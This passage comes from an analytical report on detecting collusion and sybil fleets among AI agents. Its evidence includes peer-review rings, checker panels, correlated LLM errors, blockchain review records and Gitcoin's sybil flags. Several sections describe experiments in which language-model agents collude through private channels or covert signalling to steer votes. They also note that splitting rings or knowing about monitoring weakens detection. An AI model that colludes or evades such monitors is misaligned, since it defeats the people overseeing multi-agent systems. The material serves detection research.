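Johnson's design lets dissenters regain reputation by disputing accepted entries. If a dispute leads to an entry's removal, everyone who approved the entry loses a lot of reputation and the agent that filed the dispute gains some. But only agents with a high reputation may file disputes, and an unsuccessful dispute lowers the filer's reputation. Honest agents that have often been in the minority may therefore be unable to file a dispute when they need to.

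When a bloc wins a vote, all its members gain reputation. They can also raise one another's trust scores by agreeing in reviews. Johnson limits this by starting the trust calculation from agents that an administrator already trusts, so a closed group of sybils cannot create trust on its own. Its members can still earn trust from outsiders by voting honestly on routine entries until an important one comes up.

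Minimum weights for newcomers limit the influence of each new sybil, but not the combined influence of many. If a newcomer has a tenth of an established agent's weight, 300 newcomers have as much weight as 30 established agents. Johnson concedes that enough cheap identities could outweigh legitimate, trusted agents.

None of the seven types in the simulation is a coordinated bloc. The adaptive agents build up trust and then abuse it, but each acts alone. None of the types has a private channel like the one colluding language-model agents share in the committees Mohsin and Rahman simulated. Johnson leaves a full adversarial analysis, including coordinated sybil attacks, to later work, and warns that members of a network can each follow every rule while together manipulating the outcome.

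The simulation also provides no evidence about wrongful sanctions. Johnson reports a false-positive rate for sanctions of 3.3 per cent under moderate adversity and 6.8 per cent under high adversity. These figures cannot measure how often the protocol wrongly sanctions an agent, because no agent received even the lowest sanction in any run and the rates were the same with sanctions switched off.

Another omission is honest agents that share a model and make the same mistakes. Johnson's companion survey, *From Edit Wars to Agent Consensus* (2026), reviewed 160 papers and concluded that conduct rules alone cannot stop false knowledge from building up, so a system also needs outside verification. Forty honest agents on one model could approve the same false entry without breaking any rule, and each would gain reputation for agreeing with the others.

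### Removing a group to measure its influence

Some detectors look at whether a group benefits from its votes, and not only at how similar the votes are. The idea comes from Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auctions, which charge each bidder for the effect of its presence on everyone else. To find that effect, the auctioneer works out what would have happened without the bidder. Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review*, apply the same reasoning to groups of reviewers who may be helping to get one another's papers accepted. They calculate three scores for a suspected group:

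- The promotion score is the drop in the number of accepted papers by group members when the group's reviews are removed, as a percentage of all accepted papers.
- The suppression score is the total rise in other papers' average ratings when the group's reviews are removed.
- The variance score measures how much reviewers disagree about the group's papers. Colluders' high ratings should clash with honest reviewers' lower ones.

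Each test checks whether a group's score is unusually high by comparing it with the scores of 200 random groups of the same size. At the chosen significance level of 1 per cent, the test flags a group only if at most one random group scores at least as high.

Rabinovitz and colleagues tried this on data from ICLR 2021, a machine-learning conference with 2,594 submissions, and on a smaller experiment with 136 reviewers. They inserted artificial rings of 2 to 150 members into the conference data and 2 to 70 into the smaller set, and ran each configuration 50 times. Ring members were 2.5 times as likely to review one another's papers as they would be by chance. Some rings always gave extreme ratings, while others shifted ratings only slightly, colluded half the time, or targeted only borderline papers.

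In the conference data, the three tests combined detected rings of about 20 members almost perfectly. The promotion test alone needed about 50 members. The variance test needed at least 80 and still found only the more obvious kinds of collusion. In the smaller data set, the combined tests reliably caught most strategies at about 25 members, but the variance test did not work at all.

Each test flagged fewer than 1 per cent of random groups of honest reviewers in the conference data. If an administrator acts whenever any of the three tests flags a group, the combined rate could be as high as 3 per cent. More importantly, the reported rates do not show how often the tests would flag honest specialists who share a taste in papers. The conference keeps its reviewers' identities secret, so Rabinovitz and colleagues assigned reviews to people at random, which broke any link between a reviewer's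 field and their ratings.

In the invented vote, removing the fleet changes the result from 59–41 to 29–41, which removing hardly any random group of 30 would do. But the 40 honest agents that share one model also stand out. They voted 12 to 28, while a random group of 40 voters would split about 24 to 16 in favour. Far fewer than one random group in 10,000 would be that strongly opposed.

In peer review, a test can look only for influence towards acceptance, because colluding authors want their own papers accepted. In an agent vote, the defender may not know which outcome a hidden bloc wants. A test for unusual influence in either direction would flag both the fleet and the honest agents. It could help to know who would receive money from a proposal, because the defender could then check whether a suspected group had voted to benefit its own members.

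### Finding the group in the first place

These tests need a suspected group to start from, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all. Rabinovitz and colleagues first cluster reviewers by research interests and institutions. Starting from the most suspicious clusters, a program adds or removes one reviewer at a time to raise a score. It finds the best group for each of the three scores. The researchers then make a wide list of everyone who appears in at least one of these groups and a stricter list of those who appear in at least two.

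In tests with 6,385 reviewers and one artificial ring, the wide list caught about 80 per cent of the ring, but its precision levelled off at about 55 per cent. The stricter list reached precision above 90 per cent for larger rings but caught only about 20 per cent of their members.

Small rings put honest reviewers at greater risk, because the wide list still contained about 150 people. If it caught 24 members of a ring of 30, the other 126 people on it would be honest. They would make up only 2 per cent of all honest reviewers, but about five-sixths of the list. The list as a whole would still pass the significance test, which Rabinovitz and colleagues found reliable for this list for rings of about 30 or more. A significant result is therefore evidence that the list contains a ring, but not that any particular person on it is a member.

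Splitting a ring also makes it harder to find. When Rabinovitz and colleagues divided 150 colluders into rings of fewer than 50, the stricter list missed more of them. A controller could split a fleet in the same way by giving each part a different proposal to support. The search takes about a day and a half on ordinary hardware, which is acceptable for a conference with weeks to check its reviews but too slow for a ballot that closes within a day.

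Detection fails as a ring approaches half of all reviewers. The random comparison groups come from the same pool, so they then contain about as many colluders as honest reviewers, and collusion starts to look normal. Detection got worse when the researchers inserted ten rings of 150 reviewers each, together 58 per cent of the pool.

### When colluders hold a majority of the checkers

Small review panels can have a dishonest majority even if most agents in the pool are honest. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) calculate how this affects detection in a proposed economy of the same name, where agents vote on rules and carry out paid work. For some tasks, three agents check the result, and the system accepts it if two agree.

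Let k be the number of checkers, c the number that collude, and p the chance that an honest checker notices a manipulated result. As long as honest checkers hold a majority, Ruan and Zhang put the probability of detection at

1 − (1 − p)^(k − c).

Otherwise they set it to zero. With three checkers and p = 0.5, detection falls from 87.5 per cent with no colluders to 75 per cent with one and zero with two or three.

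The formula assumes that one honest objection is enough while honest checkers are in the majority. This conflicts with the rule that two approvals settle the matter. If one checker colludes and only one of the two honest checkers notices the problem, the result still gets two approvals. The figures depend heavily on which rule applies:

| Colluding checkers | Ruan and Zhang's formula | Two objections needed | One objection triggers an investigation |
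|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Investigating every objection helps against a colluding majority, but it exposes honest agents to more false alarms. If each honest checker wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound results, three such checkers would trigger investigations of about 14 per cent of sound results. Requiring two objections would cut this to less than 1 per cent. A hostile checker could also object to everything a rival produced.

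All the inputs are assumptions. Ruan and Zhang chose p = 0.5 as the midpoint of an assumed range from 0.33 to 0.67. They also assumed that 90 per cent of agents would be willing to collude if they had nothing to lose, and that a deposit would reduce this to 12 per cent. Averaging over the possible panels gives a detection rate of 80.5 per cent. Varying the assumptions about willingness and deposits moves that rate between 30 and 87 per cent. Their experiments were still in progress, so they had not yet reported any measurements.

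In the invented vote, 30 per cent of agents belong to the fleet. If the system chose three checkers at random from a large pool with the same share, colluders would hold a majority on about 22 per cent of panels. Larger panels would lower this figure slowly, to 16 per cent with five checkers.

They help even less if honest checkers share the same blind spots. Ruan and Zhang calculate that three honest checkers whose judgements always coincide detect only 50 per cent of manipulated results, no more than a single checker would. They recommend using models from different companies. This would make honest checkers more useful without reducing anyone's vote, but it might give agents on less common models more of the work.

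AgentCity is also meant to look for blocs by flagging pairs of agents that rank the options on a ballot too similarly. Ruan and Zhang predict that it will find at least 80 per cent of coordinated blocs with five or more members. On a short ballot, however, identical rankings are weak evidence of collusion. Five options can be ranked in 120 ways, so if 100 agents ranked them at random, about 41 pairs would match exactly. A bloc of five would add only ten. Honest agents on the same model would probably match much more often than random ones.

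Repeating a check with different agents can expose even a colluding majority. *SERENE* (2024), a system for verifying outsourced computing, stores past tasks and their results, then sends out a randomly chosen task again. It reports collusion if a new result differs from the recorded majority and matches the result from another server. Suppose two of the original three servers colluded, 30 per cent of servers in the pool collude, and honest servers always give the correct result. One repeat then has a 70 per cent chance of exposing the false majority, and two have a 91 per cent chance. If all three original servers colluded, two repeats would succeed 49 per cent of the time, because both would have to reach honest servers.

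This works best for calculations with a single correct answer. If, among five honest agents, three on one model made the same mistake and two on another model gave the correct answer, *SERENE*'s rule would report collusion. On a question of preference, a second panel could disagree with the first simply because its members had different preferences.

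## Experiments with language-model agents

Experiments with real language models can measure how alike honest agents are, which researchers have to assume in simulations. The experiments can also show how agents' behaviour changes when some of them share a goal or a private channel, and whether a detector can detect the change.

### Similar wording

Agents can resemble one another in what they write, the mistakes they make and how they vote, but one kind of similarity doesn't guarantee another. Two agents may explain a sum in nearly the same words and still give different answers because one got a digit wrong. Two others may both vote against a grant for unrelated reasons.

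*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) measured how similar agents' written reasoning was. Three agents answered 100 school mathematics problems. All three ran on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model (one anyone can download), with instructions to act as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. An embedding model turned each agent's reasoning into a list of 768 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The average cosine similarity between pairs of agents was 0.888, where 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

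That average is high partly because all three agents were writing about the same problem, which would raise the similarity between any writers. The study had no comparison group of different models or of people. A second embedding model, tried on 50 of the problems, gave an average of 0.908. A defender who flagged pairs above 0.9 would therefore clear typical pairs with the first embedding model and flag them with the second.

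The same study tested a correlation discount on the agents' answers. The agents read extracts from each other's reasoning and answered again, and each vote had a weight proportional to 1 minus the agent's average similarity to the other two. This method got 87 per cent of answers correct, against 84 per cent for a plain majority of five answers from one model. In a second run both methods scored 85 per cent. With the other embedding model, the discount scored 80 per cent and the plain majority 86 per cent.

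With only three agents, the weights could hardly have mattered. If two agents agree and have similarity a, the formula gives them a combined weight that exceeds the third agent's by 1 − a, which is never negative. The discount can change the result only when all three give different answers. The experiment therefore shows little about how such a discount would work in a vote among 100 agents.

### Similar errors

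Shared mistakes are more informative than shared wording, because two competent agents should agree when they are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. The answers came from two public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and the other Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions).

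On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the Helm leaderboard, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent. A defender who treated more agreement than chance would produce as a sign of collusion would have flagged every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm.

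Sharing a developer explains only part of this. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, agree on about 74 per cent of their shared errors. An honest principal who switches to another company's leading model may therefore not look much more independent.

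Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The paper's similarity measure adjusts for accuracy and also uses the probability that each model assigns to each answer.

Models can also be closely related without anyone having said so. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection. A defender who grouped agents by model name would have separated these two.

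These figures do not show that models are more alike than people, because question writers choose wrong options to be tempting, and people who don't know the answer fall for them too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, each with ten options, that all 37 of its models answered wrongly. Random guessing would have put about 23 per cent of the models on the most popular wrong option. The actual share varied widely between questions, from about 23 per cent to 100 per cent.

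Wenger and Kenett (2025), cited by Kim and colleagues, found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's responses do.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports similar results for legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model gave the right answer. If the 15 models had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 95 per cent of the time, even if each model was right only 70 per cent of the time.

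### Similar votes

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a vote on a matter of judgement. They had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65. By the formula for the effective number of votes, 40 such models would count as about one and a half independent votes.

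That correlation probably somewhat overstates what the models have in common. Each deviation is a model's rating minus the same human rating, so if the person misjudged a CV, all 20 models appear to err in the same direction.

The researchers then imagined firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had judged independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview anywhere, but with the language models about 20 per cent received none. In a vote, 20 agents that rejected the same proposals this often would look like a bloc, even though nobody had arranged the agreement. Some of the agreement may have been correct, since every firm was filling the same job and some applicants suited it better than others.

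Gradient Institute recommends that people who monitor groups of agents treat unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel questions as a potential red flag. This is sensible advice for deciding whether to trust a conclusion, but as a test for coordination it would flag many honest agents, because separately chosen models that never communicate also agree in this way.

### Agents that know who shares their goal

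In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated a social network of 50 agents running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some of the agents had instructions to work together to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The others played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of these users shared the campaign's politics.

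The researchers ran the simulation ten times under each of three conditions. In the first, each campaign agent's instructions gave only the goal. In the second, they also named its teammates. In the third, the campaign agents met in private every five rounds to review their results and propose strategies, and a separate coordinating agent ranked the proposals and sent the top five back to everyone.

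| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible links within the group that existed | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45–0.47 |
| Share of links that went both ways | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.39–0.41 |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Overlap in what agents re-shared | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that naming teammates produces nearly as much coordination as planning together. This holds for the links between agents, which were slightly denser with naming alone than with joint planning, but it holds less well for content. Naming teammates produced only a fifth of the rise in text similarity that joint planning did, and less than half of the rise in re-sharing the same posts.

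The larger difference is between ordinary users and agents that knew only the goal. Those agents had no list of allies, but 83 per cent of their re-shares went to other campaign agents. They could probably recognise one another by the hashtag and the message.

A coordination criterion that required proof of messages between agents would therefore miss much of this behaviour. The campaign agents held no private discussion when their instructions named their teammates, because they already knew whom to support. A fleet needs even less to collude in a vote, since each agent only has to know which way to vote. Messages would not prove collusion either, because honest agents may discuss a proposal before voting.

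Dropping the requirement and judging agents by behaviour alone risks penalising honest ones. An agent that knows only its goal and supports others who appear to share it could be part of a hidden campaign or an honest cause. As with matching votes, evidence about who controls the agents would help more than evidence about whether they talked.

The simulation does not show how often a detector would confuse honest supporters of a candidate with campaign agents. The ordinary users ran on the same model as the campaign agents, which is a useful control, but they had no common task. The comparison figures also pool users from both political camps, so they don't show how alike honest supporters of one candidate would look.

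### GroupGuard

Some detectors look for collusion in the agents' discussion. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one on teams of five agents, two of them colluding. The teams discussed general knowledge, mathematics or programming questions for up to three rounds. The colluders tried to steer the team towards a wrong answer by backing each other, ganging up on one member or rejecting everyone outside their group. They succeeded in about 43 to 54 per cent of cases on average, depending on the method and the model, compared with 27 to 47 per cent for two saboteurs working separately.

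GroupGuard first labels each message as supporting another agent, questioning one or merely giving information. It then looks for subgroups that support one another heavily and direct their criticism outwards. For one kind of attack, the suspicion score is

α × (average support between members) + (1 − α) × (average criticism of outsiders),

with α set to one half. Agents that exceed a threshold have to answer test questions about how they would behave in situations such as a colleague criticising their work. If their answers confirm the suspicion, GroupGuard permanently blocks their messages to the rest of the team.

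Detection accuracy averaged between 71 and 88 per cent across the attacks and models. Much of this accuracy depended on the test questions. Without them, accuracy against colluders who faked a consensus fell from 83 to 63 per cent. If accuracy counts each agent separately, a detector that never flagged anyone would score 60 per cent, because three of the five agents are honest.

Tao and colleagues also report precision and detection rates, which can be used to estimate how many honest agents GroupGuard flagged. With two colluders in a group of five, the figures imply that it detected about 90 per cent of colluders and wrongly flagged between 7 and 20 per cent of honest agents, or about 13 per cent on average. If only one agent in 20 were colluding, just over a quarter of the agents flagged by a detector with those average rates would be colluders, so permanently blocking flagged agents would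 mostly affect honest ones.

The honest and colluding agents had the same official task and apparently the same model, since Tao and colleagues report results separately for each of three models. But no team included honest agents that had openly agreed to support one another, and GroupGuard might wrongly flag such a coalition. Its test questions give the highest suspicion score to an agent that would gather allies to answer a critic together, which is incriminating in a conspiracy but ordinary in an open campaign.

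The colluders in these tests did not adapt to the detector either. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may imitate harmless interaction.

### Colosseum and coalition advantage

Messages can also mislead, because agents may talk about colluding and then not do it, or gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured both what agents did and what they wrote. It tested 19 models on cooperative tasks such as scheduling hospital patients, assigning software jobs and arranging meetings.

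Their measure, coalition advantage, is the average regret of agents outside the suspected group minus the average regret of those inside it. An agent's regret is how much more reward it could have earned by changing its own action while everyone else's stayed the same. If two suspects have regrets of 2 and 4 points, and three other agents have regrets of 6, 8 and 10, the coalition advantage is 8 − 3 = 5.

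In one experiment, two agents had a private channel but no instruction to misuse it. Compared with runs in which everyone used one public channel, coalition advantage rose for 11 of the 19 models. On the count alone this is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about one time in three. When the two agents were told to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose for 15 models, which would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred.

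Another language model read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5. The score rose by at least one point for only 2 of the 19 models with the private channel alone, but for 15 with the added instruction. Across models, the conversation scores had a weak negative correlation with the coalition advantage, so neither measure could replace the other.

The controls here are better than in many studies, because the comparison runs had the same official goal and, in most of the experiments, a single model ran the whole team. However, Nakamura and colleagues point out that their experiments cannot separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to communicate. Two honest agents with an extra channel might also coordinate better and do better for themselves. The experiments also measured how much a known colluding pair gained, so they produced no detection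 rate or false-positive rate for finding an unknown pair.

Coalition advantage would need changing before anyone could use it on a large vote. In the invented vote, the proposal passed by 59 to 41, so no single agent could have changed the result by switching sides. If agents care only about the outcome, every agent's regret is zero, and so is the coalition advantage, even though the fleet decided the result. A defender would have to work out what would have happened if the whole group had voted differently. The tests for peer review make a similar comparison by removing a group's reviews. The defender would also need to know what each outcome was worth to each principal. The recipients of a grant may be public, but its value to everyone else usually is not.

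### Probes of internal activity

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes to study the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns which patterns in those numbers go with some property, in this case taking part in collusion.

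The training data came from actual committee votes. In each of 50 scenarios from medicine, finance, law and other fields, four agents discussed a choice between two options and then voted. In half the runs, two agents had first agreed in a private channel to steer the vote towards the worse option. In the other half, all four were honest. The researchers repeated the experiment with four open-weight models.

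The probe scores each agent, and the defender must combine the scores into a verdict on the whole committee. One method takes the highest score. Another takes the average of the two highest minus the average of the two lowest. With scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.4 and 0.2, this gives 1.9 − 0.3 = 1.6, and a large gap suggests that two agents are colluding. The second method assumes that the defender knows how many colluders to look for.

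Rose and colleagues then tested probes trained on committees on a card game in which two of four players signalled to each other through innocent-looking conversation. On each of the four models, the best method achieved an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen colluding run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Without examples of collusion, a language model that read only the conversation could not tell the two kinds of run apart. Given some examples, it caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

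These results are impressive, but they come from only 20 colluding and 20 honest runs for each model. If a threshold flagged none of the 20 honest runs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. No method of combining scores was best everywhere, so a defender who had to choose one in advance might do worse than the best result.

AUROC also measures only how well scores rank the runs, but a deployed detector needs a fixed threshold. Rose and colleagues cite later work in which Das and colleagues (2026) told colluding agents that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked the runs about as well, but the share of collusion they caught at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

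Thresholds also depend on the number of agents. Suppose honest agents' scores are independent and normally distributed, and the defender flags a committee if any agent scores more than two standard deviations above the mean. False alarms then occur about 9 per cent of the time with four honest agents and about 90 per cent of the time with 100.

Instructed collusion may differ from collusion that develops without instructions. When Rose and colleagues tested their probes on other researchers' experiments with uninstructed collusion, the results carried over only partly. In one of those experiments, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 episodes, so reading the conversations would not have helped much either.

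The honest agents in the committees ran on the same model as the colluders and had a legitimate common task, but none had both a private channel and an honest reason to coordinate. The probe may therefore have learned partly to recognise agents with a private arrangement, whatever its purpose. Mohsin and Rahman's detector flagged 76 per cent of honest coordinators, which shows how much it can matter to include such agents as a control.

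### Checking after every vote

Rose and colleagues also describe a way to accumulate evidence over time without relying on activations. A DAO that tested every agent after each vote, with a 5 per cent chance of error each time, would eventually flag nearly every honest agent. To avoid this, the defender keeps a score for each agent, starting at 1. After each vote, the defender multiplies the score by how many times more likely the observed behaviour is for a colluding agent than for an honest one, and flags the agent if the score ever reaches 20. For honest agents, the multiplier averages exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, an honest agent's score therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the checking continues.

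In the earlier example, a sign appears in 65 per cent of a fleet agent's votes and 35 per cent of a typical honest agent's. Each appearance multiplies the score by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86, and each absence divides it by the same number. The score passes 20 once appearances outnumber absences by five. A fleet agent's score passes 20 after about 17 votes on average, and a typical honest agent's has a 4.5 per cent chance of ever doing so.

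The guarantee covers only honest agents that behave as the defender assumed. As with pooled votes, it does not protect honest agents that show the sign as often as the fleet does. Kim and colleagues' findings suggest that this is a realistic worry even for agents that run on different companies' models.

### What an organiser could use in an open vote

Only two of these studies had agents vote, both in very small groups. In one, three agents voted on mathematics answers, with no colluders among them. The other used the four-agent committee. The Colombian law study found a majority by tallying 15 models' separate test answers, rather than by having the models vote. No experiment had agents act for separate principals with interests of their own, because the researchers wrote all the instructions.

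| Study | What the agents did | What an organiser would need |
|---|---|---|
| *Representational Collapse* | Voted on mathematics answers | Each agent's written reasoning |
| Kim and colleagues | Answered test questions and rated CVs | Answers to a common set of questions |
| Orlando and colleagues | Posted on a simulated social network | Public posts and links between agents |
| Tao and colleagues | Discussed questions until one agent decided | The discussion, and the right to question agents |
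| Nakamura and colleagues | Divided up work and schedules | The suspected group and every agent's rewards |
| Rose and colleagues | Voted in committees of four | Activations from inside each agent's model |

The strongest detection results depend on access to agents' activations, which is the hardest kind of access to get. In an open vote, each principal runs an agent on its own computer or through a model company, and the organiser receives only a ballot and perhaps some text. A company that runs a closed model could record activations itself, but it would have to agree to monitor its customers' agents. An operator that hosts every agent in a voting pool might also be able to record them, but it would hardly be a neutral judge, because it is the party other voters are most likely to suspect of running a fleet of agents.

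Even with access, a detector might miss some colluders. The colluders in GroupGuard's tests and in the committees knew that they had accomplices and something to hide. An agent in a fleet may know neither, because its controller can simply tell it to support a proposal. Its activations might then look the same as those of an honest agent whose principal gave it the same instruction, and test questions about its loyalties might reveal nothing.

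An entry test like *Fortytwo*'s, which uses questions with known answers, is much easier to run. Two agents that agree on nearly all their errors probably run on the same model or on closely related ones, as the Google and Writer models may be. An organiser could use the test results to choose honest test agents that resemble the real voters. Shared errors would not show that the two agents have the same controller.

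## Records from blockchains, funding rounds and agent platforms

Unlike experiments, field records seldom show who controls an account, so organisers can rarely measure how many of the accounts they flag are honest. But the records do contain behaviour by attackers and ordinary users that no researcher scripted.

### Reviewers with a common funder

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, the study of the ERC-8004 registries, covers reviews of agents on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains. The data run from the registries' launch in early 2026 to 13 May. A new account on these chains normally needs some of the chain's own currency to pay fees, so somebody has to send it a first payment. The researchers grouped reviewers who had the same first funder. If account A first funded reviewer B, and B first funded reviewer C, they put B and C in the same group. They also grouped B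 and C if A first funded B on one chain and C on another. They ignored first payments from smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain), which they treated as shared infrastructure.

As *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* reports, this rule flagged most reviewers on all three chains:

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
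| Reviews that flagged reviewers wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score, where other reviews remained | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

Removing the flagged reviews erased far more scores than it corrected. On Base, 24,822 agents lost all their reviews. Many were placeholders with no registration file, but 3,528 had a valid file and listed at least one service. Any honest operator among them would have lost its whole reputation because of who had funded its reviewers.

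Where other reviews remained, scores on Ethereum fell by a median of 11 points, which fits a campaign to inflate them. On BSC they rose by 9 points, so the flagged reviewers had given lower scores than the others. One group of 20 accounts wrote 21,863 reviews there, about three quarters of the chain's total, and gave a score of 70 in 73 per cent of them. An automated rating service could produce such a record even if its operator didn't intend to help or harm anyone. Any deception would lie in presenting the 20 accounts as separate customers, and the blockchain doesn't record whether their operator did so.

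### What a shared funder proves

A shared first funder may be a currency exchange or hosting company with many unrelated customers. Some platforms already register agents on behalf of many customers. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If a platform like this also sent each customer a little currency for fees, its customers would look like one group of sybils. Leaving out smart contracts does not prevent this, because an exchange or platform can pay from an ordinary account.

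The number of flags is little help in estimating how often the rule flagged honest reviewers. On Base, it flagged about 2,784 reviewers and cleared 289. Suppose that 90 per cent of the flags were right and that all 289 cleared reviewers were honest. The rule would have wrongly flagged 278 of 567 honest reviewers, a false-positive rate of 49 per cent. If only half the flags were right, the rate would be 83 per cent. When a rule flags nearly everyone, even a small share of wrong flags can include most of the honest participants.

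Payment records might help to separate customers from sybils. On Base, 770 reviews cited proof of payment, and the rule flagged 713 of them (92.6 per cent), the same share as among reviews with no evidence. The researchers conclude that citing a payment does not make a review more credible, because anyone can fill in that field. But they traced 669 of the citations to actual payments, all but one of which went to the same marketplace's escrow account, which holds a customer's money until the work is done. At least 600 or so of the flagged reviews must therefore cite real payments. A controller could have paid itself through the escrow or cited someone else's payment, but the reviewers could also be real customers whose accounts one company had funded.

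Behaviour can strengthen the case against a group. On Ethereum, one funder financed nine reviewers who wrote 90 reviews of just three agents, and 89 per cent of their scores were 100. The figures imply that each reviewer rated all three agents, on average more than three times each. Strangers who happened to use the same exchange would be unlikely to do that, though employees of one firm might.

The funding rule was not designed to catch the clearest fleet in the study. On Base, 80 accounts each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them never made another transaction. A single operator had funded all 80, but through a smart contract, so the rule did not count the link. The researchers found the link only by tracing the payments through the contract to the account that had triggered them. If the rule missed all 80, they made up more than a quarter of the 289 reviewers it cleared.

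The researchers recommend that the next version of ERC-8004 limit the influence of each funder or group of linked accounts, which would be gentler than deleting reviews. If 30 unrelated customers of one exchange reviewed an agent and each group were limited to one full review, each customer's review would count as a thirtieth of one. The agent would keep a score, but the limit would still penalise the customers for their choice of exchange.

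### Gitcoin checks its own flags

Gitcoin's funding formula rewards projects for having many separate donors, which gives it a strong reason to filter out sybils. Unusually, it also had people examine random samples of accounts and used their judgements to estimate the total number of sybils. The organisers could then compare that estimate with the number of accounts they had flagged.

Gitcoin flagged 16,073 of the 44,886 donors in its fourteenth round, according to its *GR14 Governance Brief*. Human reviewers flagged 641, fixed rules 6,074, and a machine-learning model 9,358. Gitcoin "squelched" these accounts, so their donations no longer affected how it divided the sponsors' matching money. The figures for earlier rounds come from the same brief and from reports by the analyst Danilo Lessa Bernardineli. For the twelfth round, the table uses the lower of two estimates in Bernardineli (2021),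 *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12*. The share for the thirteenth round comes from Bernardineli (2022), *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 13*.

| Round | Accounts flagged | Share of all donors | Estimated sybils | Flags per estimated sybil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 853 | 5.3% | about 1,030 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 8,100 | 27.9% | 4,753 | 1.70 |
| 13 | 2,071 | 11.9% | 2,453 | 0.84 |
| 14 | 16,073 | 35.8% | 9,916 | 1.62 |

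These numbers give a minimum false-positive rate. If there were 9,916 sybils in the fourteenth round and Gitcoin caught every one, the other 6,157 flagged accounts were honest. That is 18 per cent of the 34,970 honest donors, and at most 62 per cent of the flags were right. Even at the upper end of the estimate's margin of error, 11,247 sybils, Gitcoin wrongly flagged at least 14 per cent of honest donors. The real figure was probably higher, since no detector catches everyone. If Gitcoin caught 80 per cent of the 9,916 sybils, it wrongly flagged 23 per cent of honest donors.

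All of this assumes the human reviewers were right. They also judged accounts by their behaviour, without knowing who ran them, so they may have shared some of the detector's mistakes. The estimates also depend on which accounts are included. For the twelfth round, Bernardineli estimated 7,635 sybils if the sample included accounts that people had already squelched, and 4,753 if it did not. At least 465 honest donors were flagged under the first estimate, and at least 3,347 under the second.

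The lower ratios in rounds 11 and 13, both below one, do not show that the flags were accurate, because the ratio only compares the number of flagged accounts with the number of sybils. If the 2,071 accounts that Gitcoin flagged in round 13 included only half of the 2,453 sybils, more than 800 of the flagged accounts would have been honest.

A cut in spending on human evaluations partly explains what went wrong in the fourteenth round. Gitcoin paid $3,000 for 3,000 evaluations, down from $17,050 for 12,000 in the round before. With fewer human judgements to learn from, the model relied more on the fixed rules, which were also flagging more people. Gitcoin says the cut saved between $10,000 and $15,000 and left 4,833 flags less certain than they could have been. At that round's price of $1 per evaluation, having a person check each of those accounts once would have cost less than $5,000.

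Gitcoin doubted that the extra flags had materially changed the round's outcome. It also reported $879,000 of "fraud tax mitigated", which matches the flagged accounts' total donations. If more than a third of those accounts were honest, some of that money was ordinary donations to which Gitcoin had denied a subsidy.

### Newcomers, token hunters and appeals

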